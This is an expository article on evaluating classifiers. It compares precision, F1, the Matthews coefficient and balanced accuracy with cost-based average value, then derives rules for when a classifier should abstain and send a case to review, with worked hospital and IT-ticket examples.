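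Precision, the share of cases called positive that really are positive, is not an average value under any matrix. In an average value, a fixed number of extra true positives makes up for one extra false alarm, but with precision that number depends on the classifier. It is one at a precision of 50% and nine at 90%. A classifier that flags a single case and gets it right has perfect precision, however many positive cases it misses.

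F1 combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × TP / (2 × TP + FP + FN),

where TP, FP and FN are the numbers of true positives, false positives and false negatives. Its exchange rate drifts too. If F1 is to stay at some value f, turning one miss into a true positive makes up for (2 − f)/f extra false alarms. That is 3 false alarms when F1 is 0.5 and 1.5 when it is 0.8. A team that selects models by F1 therefore treats misses as less and less important as its models improve, although nothing about the patients or the components has changed.

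F-beta, the general version of the score, has a parameter β that gives recall more or less weight. *On Fβ-score and Cost-Consistency in Evaluation of Imbalanced Classification* (Avela, 2024) proves that no choice of β, cost ratio and class ratio makes F-beta rise exactly when total cost falls. The β needed would depend on the total cost itself.

A more familiar complaint about F1 is that it ignores true negatives, which Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, call a fatal flaw. On a single test set, this objection is weaker than it sounds. The number of negative cases is fixed, so the number of false alarms, which F1 counts, determines the number of true negatives.

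The Matthews coefficient is the correlation between decisions and classes. Ferrer rewrites it as

(hit rate − false-alarm rate) × √[π(1 − π) / (q(1 − q))],

where the hit rate is the same as recall, the false-alarm rate is the share of negative cases called positive, π is the prevalence and q is the share of cases that the classifier calls positive. The square root gets larger as q moves away from one half, so of two classifiers with the same positive difference between the rates, the one with the more lopsided decisions gets the higher score. Ferrer gives an example with 500 positive and 500 negative cases:

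| Misses | False alarms | Accuracy | F1 | Matthews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 250 | 75% | 0.80 | 0.58 |
| 125 | 125 | 75% | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 250 | 0 | 75% | 0.67 | 0.58 |

The second classifier's error counts are exactly halfway between those of the other two, so under any value matrix its average value is also halfway between theirs. But its Matthews coefficient is the lowest of the three, a ranking that no value matrix can produce.

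F1 can also make a useless classifier look good. Ferrer describes one that makes 10 misses and 90 false alarms on 100 positive and 900 negative cases. Calling everything negative would also produce 100 errors, so if all errors cost the same, the classifier's normalised expected cost is 1. Its F1 is 0.64 (Ferrer prints 0.62), while calling everything negative scores 0 and calling everything positive scores 0.18. Someone who thinks this classifier is better than nothing presumably minds misses more than false alarms. Setting the cost of a miss at twice that of a false alarm makes this preference explicit and lowers the normalised expected cost to 0.55.

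The choice among these metrics makes no difference in one common situation, when the number of positive predictions is fixed. Suppose a hospital will fill all 20 places in a programme with the patients that a model ranks highest. Every classifier then labels exactly 20 patients positive, so one more true positive always means one fewer false alarm and one fewer miss. Precision, recall, F1, accuracy and the Matthews coefficient all rise with the number of true positives, and so does average value under any reasonable matrix. Flores and colleagues prove this for precision, recall and net benefit.

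When there is no such quota, Ferrer (2025), in *No Need for Ad-Hoc Substitutes*, recommends expected cost over F-beta and the Matthews coefficient. *Good practices for evaluation of machine learning systems* (2024) gives the same advice. It also warns against averaging F1 scores over more than two classes, because this treats a single decision per case as several separate detection problems. Expected cost is already standard in research on recognising speakers and languages from recordings, but Ferrer knows of no other field where it is.

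### The dispute over balanced accuracy

Balanced accuracy is the average of recall and specificity. Dyrland and colleagues list it among the metrics that can't rank all pairs of classifiers correctly in any classification problem, but their own factory example contradicts this. Half of the factory's components are short-lived, so balanced accuracy equals accuracy, which they accept as ranking classifiers correctly when all errors cost the same.

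The claim fails on unbalanced test sets as well. If a share π of the test cases is positive, then

balanced accuracy = (true-positive share) / (2π) + (true-negative share) / (2(1 − π)).

The proportion of positive cases, π, is fixed on any one test set, so balanced accuracy equals the average value under a matrix that assigns 1/(2π) to a true positive, 1/(2(1 − π)) to a true negative and 0 to an error. Both measures therefore rank classifiers on that test set identically. Avela reaches the same result differently, by showing that balanced accuracy and total cost give the same ranking if the ratio of the cost of a miss to the cost of a false alarm equals the ratio of negative to positive cases. *Metrics reloaded* (2022), a set of recommendations for medical image analysis, and Ferrer both list balanced accuracy as a special case of expected cost.

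Dyrland and colleagues rule out balanced accuracy because the relative weights it gives the two classes depend on how common the classes are. Ruling out such weights is sensible for a metric that should represent the same values on every test set. But balanced accuracy doesn't necessarily misrank classifiers on any particular test set.

Ferrer's treatment is more useful in practice because it states balanced accuracy's assumption explicitly, which is that the cost of an error is inversely proportional to the frequency of the true class. The drug-discovery test set had 326 active molecules and 3,262 inactive ones, so balanced accuracy treats a missed active molecule as ten times as bad as a false alarm. In a batch with 1% active molecules it would be 99 times as bad, though an active molecule is worth no more to the company than before. Balanced accuracy is the right metric when the best threshold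 equals the prevalence, which can happen but needs checking. A small mismatch between the cost ratio and the class ratio does little harm. In Avela's example, with 20 negative cases for every positive one, a true cost ratio 10% higher than the class ratio distorted the ranking only slightly.

Collot and colleagues recommend balanced accuracy for a purpose that average value doesn't cover. They work on choosing a "judge", typically a language model that labels the outputs of other models, for instance as violating a safety policy or not. They compare two judges on 1,000 labelled outputs, of which 83 are violations:

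| | Violations found | False alarms | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 63 | 133 | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| Judge B | 47 | 69 | 0.90 | 0.75 |

Judge A finds 16 more violations than the other judge but raises 64 more false alarms. If the judge were used to block individual outputs, A would be better only when missing a violation is more than four times as bad as a false alarm. Collot and colleagues call A the correct choice without giving any error costs because they use the judge to compare how often several models break the policy. If a model's true violation rate rises by some amount, the rate the judge reports rises by that amount times (hit rate − false-alarm rate). A steady false-alarm rate adds about the same amount to every model's reported rate and largely cancels out of the comparison, but a small difference between the hit rate and the false-alarm rate makes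 the models harder to tell apart. Balanced accuracy is half of that difference plus one half, so it is the right metric for this use.

In 100,000 simulated scenarios with three judges each, choosing the judge with the highest balanced accuracy identified the one that best ranked the models in 75% of cases, compared with 68% for accuracy and 62% for F1. The case for average value assumes that each decision has its own consequences and that these add up. Here the judge's individual labels matter only through the comparison between models, so the result doesn't contradict that case.

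### How often do the metrics mislead?

A metric that isn't an average value could still give the right ranking most of the time, and a value matrix full of bad guesses could give the wrong one. Dyrland and colleagues ran a simulation to compare the two risks. Using their scale from 0 for the worst cell to 1 for the best, they repeated these steps a million times:

1. Draw a "true" value matrix at random, with correct decisions worth more than errors.
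2. Add random errors to its cells to get a faulty matrix.
3. Draw a prevalence between 0 and 100%, all equally likely.
4. Draw two classifiers, each with a recall and a specificity between 50% and 100%. The two rates are independent, and high ones are more likely, with a median of 85%.
5. Check whether each metric, and the faulty matrix, puts the two classifiers in the same order as the true matrix.

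Accuracy did best of the standard metrics, misranking 8.7% of pairs. The faulty matrix misranked 4% when its errors had a standard deviation of 0.1. It lost its advantage over accuracy once the standard deviation reached roughly 0.15 to 0.25, the lower figure being for less favourable assumptions about the true matrices. At 0.25, the faulty matrix could be almost anything. The factory's best and worst cells are $500 apart, so an error of 0.1 is $50, the entire cost of a false alarm.

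In this simulation, fairly rough guesses about values did better than a standard metric, which answers the objection that using such guesses in a value matrix must do more harm. The percentages depend on invented distributions, and Dyrland and colleagues call their answer cursory because a proper one would need a survey of real classification problems and their values.

The results depend heavily on the simulation drawing recall and specificity independently, which makes one classifier better on both in half of all pairs. Accuracy and any reasonable value matrix rank those pairs correctly. All of their mistakes come from the other half, where one classifier has higher recall and the other has higher specificity. Accuracy misranks about 17% of these harder pairs, and the faulty matrix about 8%. Competing models with similar skill but different thresholds would mostly form harder pairs.

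The other choice is the distribution of true matrices. When Dyrland and colleagues draw them uniformly, only about 13% have one error costing at least ten times as much as the other, as in the factory. In their alternative version, the matrices cluster around the one for accuracy, which favors accuracy. Some real problems are far more lopsided. Lombardo and colleagues cite estimates that failing to predict a bankruptcy costs 10 to 50 times as much as a false alarm. The simulation also counts all misranked pairs equally, so misranking two nearly equal classifiers counts as much as an expensive mistake.

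Lombardo and colleagues ran a different simulation, of customers who may cancel a subscription. They varied the prevalence and the cost ratio, and checked how well each metric's ranking matched the ranking by total cost. Accuracy did well when the two errors cost about the same or when errors on the more common class cost more. Balanced accuracy and the Matthews coefficient did well mainly when errors on the rarer class cost more, by about the same factor as that class was rarer. Weighted accuracy did well almost everywhere, even though it used average costs and customers brought in different amounts of revenue.

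The simulated classifiers, however, flagged customers at random and differed only in how many they flagged. A random classifier's balanced accuracy stays close to one half however many customers it flags, so the differences in balanced accuracy between these classifiers were mostly noise. The simulation is a good guide to which combinations of cost and prevalence suit each metric, but it probably exaggerates how badly the metrics perform under other combinations, because real classifiers also differ in skill.

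## Pricing abstention and deciding when to abstain

The factory's two classifiers label every component. If a classifier may abstain instead, someone has to set the cost of abstaining. If abstaining cost nothing, the classifier should abstain whenever there is any doubt about a case, and if it cost enough, the classifier should never abstain.

### Chow's rule

In the simplest version a correct label costs 0, any error costs 1, and abstaining costs r whatever the true class. If the most probable class has probability q, naming it is wrong with probability 1 − q, so it costs 1 − q on average. Abstaining is cheaper when 1 − q is greater than r, that is, when

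q < 1 − r.

Chow's rule, from Chow's 1957 and 1970 papers on character recognition, sets the probability below which a classifier should abstain. If checking a case by hand costs a tenth as much as an error, the classifier should abstain whenever its best guess has a probability below 90%.

With two classes, the more probable one always has a probability of at least 50%, so choosing it has an expected cost of at most 0.5. Abstaining therefore never lowers the expected cost once the abstention cost r reaches 0.5. With ten classes, as in digit recognition, the most probable class can have a probability as low as 10%, so abstaining can be worthwhile for any r below 0.9. At r = 0.6, where a binary classifier never abstains, a digit classifier still abstains when its most probable digit has a probability below 40%.

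For a binary classifier, the rule means abstaining when the probability of the positive class lies between r and 1 − r. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that applying the rule doesn't require the exact probability. At r = 0.2, for example, cases with an 88% and a 96% chance of being positive both get the positive label. The probabilities need to be accurate near the two thresholds, but elsewhere an error matters only if it moves a case across one of them.

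### Different costs for the two classes

Chow's rule treats a missed tumour like a false alarm, and it charges the same for a delay to a sick patient as for a delay to a healthy one. To drop both assumptions, write cFN for the cost of a miss and cFP for the cost of a false alarm (the M and F of the earlier threshold formula). Abstaining costs r1 on a positive case and r0 on a negative one. All four are measured from the correct decision on the same case, so correct decisions cost zero. Nothing is lost by this, because subtracting a constant from a column of the matrix leaves the best decision unchanged. For a case with probability p of being positive, the costs are:

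| Decision | Truly positive | Truly negative | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call it positive | 0 | cFP | (1 − p) × cFP |
| Call it negative | cFN | 0 | p × cFN |
| Abstain | r1 | r0 | p × r1 + (1 − p) × r0 |

Abstaining beats calling the case negative when

p × r1 + (1 − p) × r0 < p × cFN.

Moving the p terms to the right gives (1 − p) × r0 < p × (cFN − r1). Dividing by (1 − p) and by (cFN − r1) leaves the odds of the positive class, p/(1 − p), on one side, and they must be greater than r0/(cFN − r1). The same steps with the first row show that abstaining beats calling the case positive when the odds are less than (cFP − r0)/r1. So the classifier should abstain when

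r0 / (cFN − r1) < p / (1 − p) < (cFP − r0) / r1.

Suppose a miss costs 50, a false alarm costs 10, and abstaining costs 5 on a positive case and 2 on a negative one. The lower limit is 2/45 in odds, a probability of about 4.3%. The upper limit is 8/5, or about 61.5%. Without the option to abstain, the threshold would be 10/60, or 16.7%. For four cases the expected costs are:

| Chance of being positive | Call it negative | Call it positive | Abstain | Best decision |
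|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.00 | 9.80 | 2.06 | Call it negative |
| 10% | 5.00 | 9.00 | 2.30 | Abstain |
| 30% | 15.00 | 7.00 | 2.90 | Abstain |
| 70% | 35.00 | 3.00 | 4.10 | Call it positive |

The abstention range is asymmetric around 50%, so abstaining on the cases closest to 50% would send the wrong ones to review. A case that is 94% likely to be negative goes to a reviewer, because there is a 6% chance that it is positive and labeling it negative would then cost 50. A case that is only 65% likely to be positive gets the positive label without review.

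Near the edges of the range, abstaining costs about as much as classifying. At 5%, for example, calling the case negative costs 2.50 and abstaining costs 2.15. A rough estimate of r1 or r0 therefore does limited damage, because the wrong decisions it causes are mostly on cases near those edges.

### When abstaining never pays

The range is empty if its lower limit is not below its upper one. Cross-multiplying r0/(cFN − r1) < (cFP − r0)/r1 and cancelling the product r0 × r1, which appears on both sides, gives

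r0/cFP + r1/cFN < 1.

In the example the sum is 2/10 + 5/50 = 0.3, well below 1.

The sum equals the cost of abstaining divided by the expected cost of a forced label at the forced-choice threshold, where that expected cost is highest. At this threshold, 16.7%, either label has an expected cost of 8.33 and abstaining costs 2.50, so the ratio is 0.3. If abstaining doesn't reduce the expected cost there, it doesn't reduce it anywhere, so any abstention range must include the threshold.

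Hu (2011), in *What are the Differences between Bayesian Classifiers and Mutual-Information Classifiers?*, derived the two limits and this condition in a general form that also allows correct decisions to have a cost. Hu notes that the condition implies Chow's ordering of the losses, with abstention between an error and a correct answer. The ordering doesn't guarantee the condition, however. If abstaining cost 30 on a positive case and 6 on a negative one, it would still cost less than the error in each column, but the sum would be 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2, so the classifier should never abstain. Abstention would be useless in the same way as the advertisement that earned $0.90 from everyone.

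If abstaining costs the same amount r on both classes, the probability limits simplify to r/cFN and 1 − r/cFP. With r = 3 in the example, they are 6% and 70%. The condition becomes r < cFN × cFP / (cFN + cFP), which Hu credits to Tadeusz Pietraszek. In the example, this means r must be below 8.33. Setting both error costs to 1 gives Chow's rule, where r must be below one half.

As in the advertising example, the two thresholds leave one of the costs undetermined. Hu shows that different sets of costs can produce the same abstaining classifier, which makes it hard to infer the costs from a doctor's stated thresholds.

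### What goes into the cost of abstaining

The application often determines the cost of an error, but Hu observes that the cost of abstaining is generally unknown. Zhang and Hu (2013) add in *A New Strategy of Cost-Free Learning in the Class Imbalance Problem* that there seems to be no proper guideline for setting it. A workable method is to trace what happens by default to a case when the classifier abstains, and add up the consequences.

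Suppose a specialist reviews each case on which the classifier abstains. The review has a fee, it takes time, and the specialist sometimes gets the answer wrong. So

r1 = fee + harm of delay to a positive case + (1 − sensitivity) × cFN

r0 = fee + harm of delay to a negative case + (1 − specificity) × cFP,

where sensitivity is another name for recall and both rates are the specialist's. With a fee of 1, a sensitivity of 95%, a specificity of 90% and no harm from delay, r1 is 1 + 0.05 × 50 = 3.5 and r0 is 1 + 0.10 × 10 = 2. Most of r1 comes from the specialist's misses and not from the fee. If waiting for the review also did a sick patient harm worth 1.5, r1 would be 5, as in the worked example.

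The 95% sensitivity has to hold for the cases the specialist will actually see. A hospital may know how well its specialists do on patients in general, but the classifier refers the difficult ones. If sensitivity on those is only 80%, r1 rises from 3.5 to 1 + 0.20 × 50 = 11, and the range for abstaining changes from 4.1%–69.6% to 4.9%–42.1%. The upper limit drops much more than the lower one rises because a reviewer who misses one positive case in five is little help on a case that is probably positive. For a patient with a 60% chance of disease, a positive call costs 4 on average. Using the 95% figure, a hospital would expect a review to cost 2.90 and would order one, but its true expected cost is 7.40.

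The cost of abstaining both depends on and determines which cases go to review. One solution is to set a cost, check how well the reviewers do on the cases they receive, and adjust it. Another is to let the cost vary by case. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) gives a version of Chow's rule in which each case x has its own abstention cost c(x), and the classifier abstains when its best guess has a probability of at most 1 − c(x). A blurred scan that the specialist could not read either could then have a higher abstention cost than a clear one.

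Putting the two formulas into the existence condition, and leaving out delay, gives a test of whether a reviewer is worth having at all:

fee × (1/cFN + 1/cFP) < sensitivity + specificity − 1.

With the costs above, the left side is 0.12 times the fee. At a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 90%, a fee of up to about 7.1 can be worth paying for some cases. If sensitivity falls to 80% and specificity stays the same, the limit is about 5.8. A reviewer who tossed a coin would have a sensitivity and a specificity of 50%, which makes the right side zero, so the review would have no value even without a fee.

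When nobody reviews the cases a classifier abstains on, abstaining is a separate decision only if it leads to a different outcome from predicting either class. A spam filter that abstains by leaving the message in the inbox has done the same thing as calling it legitimate, so r0 is 0, r1 equals cFN, and the sum in the existence condition is exactly 1.

*An Optimal Reject Rule for Binary Classifiers* (Tortorella, 2000) shows how much depends on what one assumes about that path. Tortorella trained a small neural network to detect diabetes from the records of 768 women and tried seven sets of values. Each set gave abstaining a value of −12.5, described as related to the price of a new classification by another system. Abstention was usable in only three of the seven. In one of the four where it was not, a true positive was worth 400, a true negative 200, a miss −50 and a false alarm −25. Measured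 from the correct decision, abstaining then costs 412.5 on a positive case and 212.5 on a negative one, so the ratios of abstention cost to error cost sum to 212.5/225 + 412.5/450 = 1.86.

But that treats the 400 as lost whenever the network abstains. If the other system then recognises the disease, the patient still gets the benefit, and the only cost of abstaining is the 12.5. If the other system were perfect, the sum would fall to 0.08, and abstaining would be worthwhile over a very wide range. The second set of figures fits Tortorella's own description of the cost of abstaining better.

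In the three settings that allowed abstention, a true positive was worth 50 and a true negative 25, and Tortorella reports a higher average value with abstention each time. There is a slip in the comparison. The printed averages without abstention weight each class by its share of the cases, but those with abstention simply add the result for diabetic women to the result for healthy ones. About 35% of the women had diabetes, and weighting the printed rates accordingly gives the last column:

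| Value of a miss and of a false alarm | Without abstention | With abstention, as printed | With abstention, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| −100 and −50 | 9.2 | 16.1 | 5.0 |
| −200 and −100 | −7.2 | −4.0 | −3.9 |
| −400 and −200 | −40.0 | −26.1 | −10.8 |

Abstention helped a great deal when error costs were very high and did harm when they were lowest. In principle the option can't do harm, since one is free not to use it, but Tortorella had to estimate the thresholds from a sample. Only 154 women were left over from training, and they had to be used both to choose the thresholds and to run the test. In the first setting the sum is 0.92, so there was little to gain from abstaining, and a small error in the thresholds could easily outweigh that gain.

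### When reviewers are scarce

Charging a fee of 1 assumes that the reviewer always has time for one more case. Review hours are often limited, and then each case sent for review also takes a place that another case could have had.

Six cases arrive, with the costs of the worked example (50, 10, 5 and 2), and the specialist has time for two of them:

| Chance of being positive | Cost of the better label | Cost of review | Saving from review |
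|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.50 | 2.15 | 0.35 |
| 10% | 5.00 | 2.30 | 2.70 |
| 20% | 8.00 | 2.60 | 5.40 |
| 30% | 7.00 | 2.90 | 4.10 |
| 45% | 5.50 | 3.35 | 2.15 |
| 60% | 4.00 | 3.80 | 0.20 |

All six cases lie between 4.3% and 61.5%, so a specialist with unlimited time would see them all. If the specialist can see only two, the best choices are the cases at 20% and 30%, because referring them saves the most. The case at 45% is closest to 50% but ranks fourth in savings.

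The hospital can reach the same choice by adding the same surcharge to the price of abstaining for both classes and raising it until only two cases are left in the abstention range. Any surcharge between 2.70 and 4.10 works here. A surcharge of 3 raises r1 to 8 and r0 to 5, which narrows the range to between 10.6% and 38.5%. The surcharge is what one more place with the specialist would be worth, so the hospital can also use it to decide whether to hire another specialist. If an extra review would save 2.70 more than the usual fee and the hospital could buy one for 1 above that fee, it should.

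In a running service, cases arrive over time, so the hospital has to set the surcharge from past data and adjust it as the queue grows or shrinks. A rise in the disease's prevalence doesn't itself change the thresholds, so a case with a 30% chance of being positive should still get the same decision. But it may change how many cases fall between the thresholds, and therefore the specialist's workload.

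### Targets instead of prices

Many people would rather not assign a cost to abstention. *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2023) gives the example of errors and abstentions whose costs come in different physical units, which makes them hard to put on a single scale. Pietraszek (2005) proposed two alternatives. In the bounded-abstention model, the user sets a minimum coverage and asks for the lowest possible risk, meaning the average cost of errors on the cases the classifier labels. In the bounded-improvement model, the user sets a maximum risk and asks for the highest possible coverage.

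Franc and colleagues proved that these two models and Chow's pricing all lead to the same kind of rule. The lowest expected cost of any label for a case is called the conditional risk of that case. The classifier chooses the label with that cost if the conditional risk is below a cut-off, and abstains if it is above. Only the cut-off is set differently. Under pricing, it is the cost of abstaining, and under a target, it is whatever value makes the classifier meet the target on the population in question.

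A coverage or risk target implies a price for abstaining, as an example with 100 cases shows. Errors cost 1, and the best label has a 2% chance of being wrong on 60 of the cases and a 10% chance on the other 40. If the target is a coverage of 80%, the classifier should label all 60 easier cases and 20 of the harder ones, chosen at random. If the target is instead a risk of at most 4%, the answer is the same, because 60 × 2% + 20 × 10% comes to 3.2 expected errors, which is 4% of the 80 labelled cases. Both targets put the cut-off at 10%, which amounts to pricing an abstention at a tenth of an error. At that price, labelling a harder case has the same expected cost as abstaining, so a user who set the price directly would not care how many of the 40 were labelled. The only thing a target requires that a price doesn't is a random choice among cases at the cut-off, which Franc and colleagues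 include in their rule. This choice rarely matters when conditional risks vary smoothly, because few cases then fall exactly on the cut-off.

The price implied by a risk target is never lower than the target. Franc and Prusa (2019), in *On Discriminative Learning of Prediction Uncertainty*, express the cut-off as the target risk plus a number b that is at least zero. In the example b is 6%. The target limits the average risk over all labelled cases, so the easy ones leave room for some that are worse than average. A manager who asks for "no more than 4% errors" may therefore still accept labels on some cases with a higher chance of error.

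Because the implied price depends on the mix of cases, it can change when nothing about the errors or the reviewers has. Suppose a classifier's chance of error is spread evenly between 0 and 50% over its cases. To keep risk at 5%, it must label only those with less than a 10% chance of error, which are a fifth of the total. Now the hospital routes an equal number of very easy cases through the same classifier, and it never gets these wrong. The implied prices, as fractions of an error, are:

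| Target | Original cases | With the easy cases added |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of at most 5% | 0.10 | 0.28 |
| Coverage of at least 80% | 0.40 | 0.30 |

Under the risk target, a patient whose label has a 25% chance of being wrong now gets the label instead of seeing a specialist, just because other patients are easy to classify. Under the coverage target, a patient whose label has a 35% chance of being wrong now sees a specialist instead of getting the label. A target makes sense when it reflects a real limit, such as a fixed number of specialists or a legal maximum on the error rate. When it stands in for a price that nobody wanted to set, it's worth calculating the implied price and asking whether anyone would defend it.

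The equivalence assumes that abstaining costs the same on every case, although Franc and colleagues allow any costs for the errors. When r1 and r0 differ, no single cut-off on conditional risk gives the best rule. In the worked example, conditional risk is 2.13 at the lower limit of 4.3% and 3.85 at the upper limit of 61.5%. With the six cases above and three places for review, minimising risk on the labelled cases would give the third place to the case at 45%, whose best label costs 5.50. That place should go to the case at 10%, because reviewing a case that is probably negative costs less and the total saving is larger.

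One response, used in *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) and in Guan's *MOBA* (2019), is to set a separate limit on abstentions for each class. Guan's method minimises the error rates on both classes at the same time, while capping the share of positive cases and the share of negative cases on which the classifier may abstain. Lowering one error rate usually raises the other, so the method produces a set of threshold pairs, none of which beats another on both rates. To choose a pair, the user still has to weigh misses against false alarms. The user also has to set the limits, and Zhang and Hu say that targets in general are hard to set without prior knowledge.

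Zhang and Hu try to set thresholds without specifying costs or targets in advance. They choose the thresholds that maximise normalised mutual information, a measure of how much the classifier's decisions reveal about the true classes, and then calculate which costs would have led to those thresholds. They call these costs objective because the data alone determine them, and suggest using them as a reference for people who have to specify their own. But this dependence on the data is a flaw when the costs are meant to value errors and abstentions, because they change with the mix of cases, as the weights in balanced accuracy do.

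### When the probabilities are wrong

All these rules assume correct probabilities. In *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability*, Fumera, Roli and Giacinto (2000) examined Chow's rule when the probabilities are wrong. Suppose all errors cost 1 and abstaining costs 0.2, so that a label needs a probability of at least 80%. A classifier overstates its confidence in one class, so that its stated 88% is really 80%, and understates its confidence in the other, so that its stated 75% is really 80%. A single threshold of 80% then accepts some labels of the first class that should have gone to review, and sends to review some labels of the second class that should have been accepted. Raising the threshold reduces the first problem but worsens the second. Using a threshold of 88% for the first class and 75% for the second fixes both.

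Fumera and colleagues report a proof that, for any abstention rate, there are class-specific thresholds that give at least as high an accuracy on the cases the classifier labels as Chow's single threshold. This guarantee is weak, because one can always set all the thresholds to the same value, so what matters is how much they improve accuracy on real data. They tested this on satellite-style images of farmland near Feltwell in England, assigning each pixel to one of five types of ground cover, such as sugar beet, potatoes or bare soil. They used two classifiers, a neural network and one that labels a pixel by its 21 nearest neighbours in the training data. For both, the class-specific thresholds gave higher accuracy than the single threshold at abstention rates up to 20%.

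The experiment overstates the advantage, because Fumera and colleagues chose the thresholds on the same 5,820 pixels they used for the test. Five thresholds can fit chance patterns in a test set better than one can. The case for per-class thresholds doesn't depend on the experiment, though, since the two-class example above needs only probabilities that are off in opposite directions. *Learning When to Say "I Don't Know"* (2022) also learns a threshold for each class, without requiring a price or a target from the user.

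These thresholds differ between classes for a different reason than the 4.3% and 61.5% limits in the worked example. Fumera and colleagues count all errors equally, so their thresholds differ only to compensate for faulty probabilities. With perfect probabilities, their thresholds would all be equal, but the limits in the worked example would not change. Tuning two thresholds on data with the full costs corrects for both unequal costs and faulty probabilities, but doesn't show how much of the gap between the thresholds comes from the costs. If the costs later change, the tuning has to be repeated. Correcting the probabilities first, as Dyrland and colleagues do for the drug molecules, and then applying the formula keeps the two corrections separate.

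How well a classifier can decide when to abstain depends on how its probabilities are corrected. In *Calibrating Conditional Risk*, Vasilyev, Wang and colleagues (2026) estimated an image classifier's expected loss on each picture, so that a system could defer to an expert when the estimate was high. Calculating the loss from predicted probabilities worked better than training a separate model to predict it directly, and better probabilities helped. For their weakest classifier, using probabilities from a stronger network reduced the average error of the estimates from 0.96 to 0.28. But rescaling the stronger network's probabilities, a standard way to improve calibration, raised the error to 1.71. Calibration concerns averages over many cases, but deciding whether to abstain on one picture requires a good probability for that picture.

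A threshold on the classifier's probabilities will not catch a novel case that receives an extreme probability. Hendrickx and colleagues describe a common remedy, a separate filter that compares each case with the training data and sends unusual ones to review before they reach the classifier. In *SCOD*, Franc, Paplham and Prusa show that when both kinds of doubt are present, the best rule combines the conditional risk with a score for how unfamiliar the case looks. This rule can send a case to review because it is fairly risky and somewhat unfamiliar, even if neither would be enough alone.

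## How abstention changes which classifier is preferred

Suppose a hospital tests two classifiers, X and Y, on 1,000 patients, 100 of whom have the disease. As in the earlier worked example, a miss costs 50 and a false alarm costs 10, while abstaining costs 5 for a patient with the disease and 2 for a patient without it. The hospital first makes each classifier label every patient, then lets it abstain.

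| | Misses | False alarms | Abstains on positives | Abstains on negatives | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X, labels everyone | 10 | 90 | 0 | 0 | 1,400 |
| Y, labels everyone | 20 | 50 | 0 | 0 | 1,500 |
| X, may abstain | 6 | 50 | 20 | 100 | 1,100 |
| Y, may abstain | 3 | 15 | 25 | 80 | 585 |

Without abstention, Y is more accurate than X (93% versus 90%), but X costs less because it misses half as many patients. With abstention, Y costs only slightly more than half as much as X.

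To see why, assume that each classifier labels the remaining patients as before. X abstains on 120 patients and would have mislabelled 44 of them (4 misses and 40 false alarms). Abstaining avoids 600 in error costs but costs 300. Y abstains on 105 patients and would have mislabelled 52 of them, including 17 of its 20 misses. Abstaining avoids 1,200 in error costs but costs 285. X makes fewer misses than Y, but it makes most of them with high confidence, so it doesn't abstain on them.

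*Performance measures for classification systems with rejection* (Condessa, Bioucas-Dias and Kovačević, 2015) defines rejection quality as the ratio of wrong to right labels among the rejected cases, divided by the same ratio among all cases. X scores 5.2 and Y scores 13.

Choosing by accuracy would have favored Y from the start, but only by luck. If Y had missed 4 of the 25 positive patients on whom it abstains, it would cost 1,235 and X would still be the better choice, but Y's accuracy would be unchanged.

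### What abstaining would have to cost for X to win

If the cost of abstaining on a patient with the disease, r1, rises and each classifier still abstains on the same patients as before, Y costs 460 + 25 × r1 and X costs 1,000 + 20 × r1. The two costs are equal at r1 = 108, more than twice the cost of a miss, so Y costs less than X at any sensible value of r1 if both abstain.

But the hospital can also use X without abstention at a cost of 1,400, which is less than the cost of Y once r1 exceeds 37.6. (For X, abstaining stops being worthwhile at r1 = 20.) In practice the hospital would reset the thresholds as r1 rose, and both classifiers would abstain less, so the switch from Y to X could come at a somewhat different value of r1. If the probabilities are correct, the switch would have to come before r1 reaches 40, because at r0 = 2 no classifier gains from abstaining above that value.

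Sometimes one classifier is better whichever abstention cost is chosen. Condessa and colleagues assign each error a cost of 1 and each abstention a cost between 0 and 1. If two classifiers abstain equally often, the one with more correct labels is better at every abstention cost in this range. If they make equally many errors on the cases they label, the one that abstains less is better. Both results follow from a more general check. Total cost is a linear function of the abstention cost, so a classifier with a lower total cost at both 0 and 1 also has a lower total cost at every value in between. At 0, the classifier with fewer errors has the lower total cost. At 1, where abstaining is as bad as an error, it is the one with more correct labels. Y makes 18 errors to X's 56 and gives 877 correct labels to X's 824, so Y is better at every abstention cost from 0 to 1.

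With class-dependent costs, a classifier is better whatever the costs only if it passes the check on each class. Y fails on the positive class because it has fewer true positives than X (72 against 74), although it also has fewer misses. X could therefore be better if false alarms had almost no cost and abstaining on a sick patient were almost as bad as a miss.

### The value metric

If all errors cost the same, and so do all abstentions, one number describes the costs. Casati, Noël and Yang (2021), in *On the Value of ML Models*, set the value of abstaining to 0 and the value of a correct label to 1. An error is then worth −ω, where

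ω = (value of abstaining − value of an error) / (value of a correct label − value of abstaining).

The average value is

value = share correct − ω × share wrong.

Both shares are fractions of all cases, including those on which the classifier abstains. A negative value means the user would do better to ignore the classifier and send every case down the default path.

*Cost-Aware Abstention for LLM-Based IT Ticket Classification* (Gupta, 2026) studies the routing of requests to a company's IT department. It assumes that a correct routing costs 0, sorting by a person costs 1, and a wrong routing costs 5, so the penalty ω is (5 − 1)/(1 − 0) = 4.

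Relative to a correct label, abstaining costs 1 and an error costs 1 + ω. Under Chow's rule, a well-calibrated classifier should therefore abstain when the probability of its most likely label is below ω/(1 + ω), which is 80% for the IT requests.

When ω = 0, an error is no worse than abstaining, so the classifier should label everything and its value is its accuracy. Sayin, Yang and colleagues (*Rethinking and recomputing the value of machine learning models*, 2025) conclude that anyone who compares models by accuracy implicitly sets the cost of errors to zero. This is true only if the models may abstain. If they must label every case, their value is accuracy − ω × (1 − accuracy), which rises with accuracy whatever the penalty.

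### The value curve

Someone who publishes a classifier usually doesn't know its users' penalties, so Casati and colleagues plot value against ω, resetting the threshold for each ω. They call the result a value operating characteristic (VOC) curve.

Suppose two hypothetical classifiers, P and Q, are both well calibrated. P is right 85% of the time and assigns 85% confidence to every case. Q is right 80% of the time and assigns 95% confidence to half its cases and 65% to the other half.

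| Penalty ω | Threshold | Value of P | Value of Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.70 | 0.60 |
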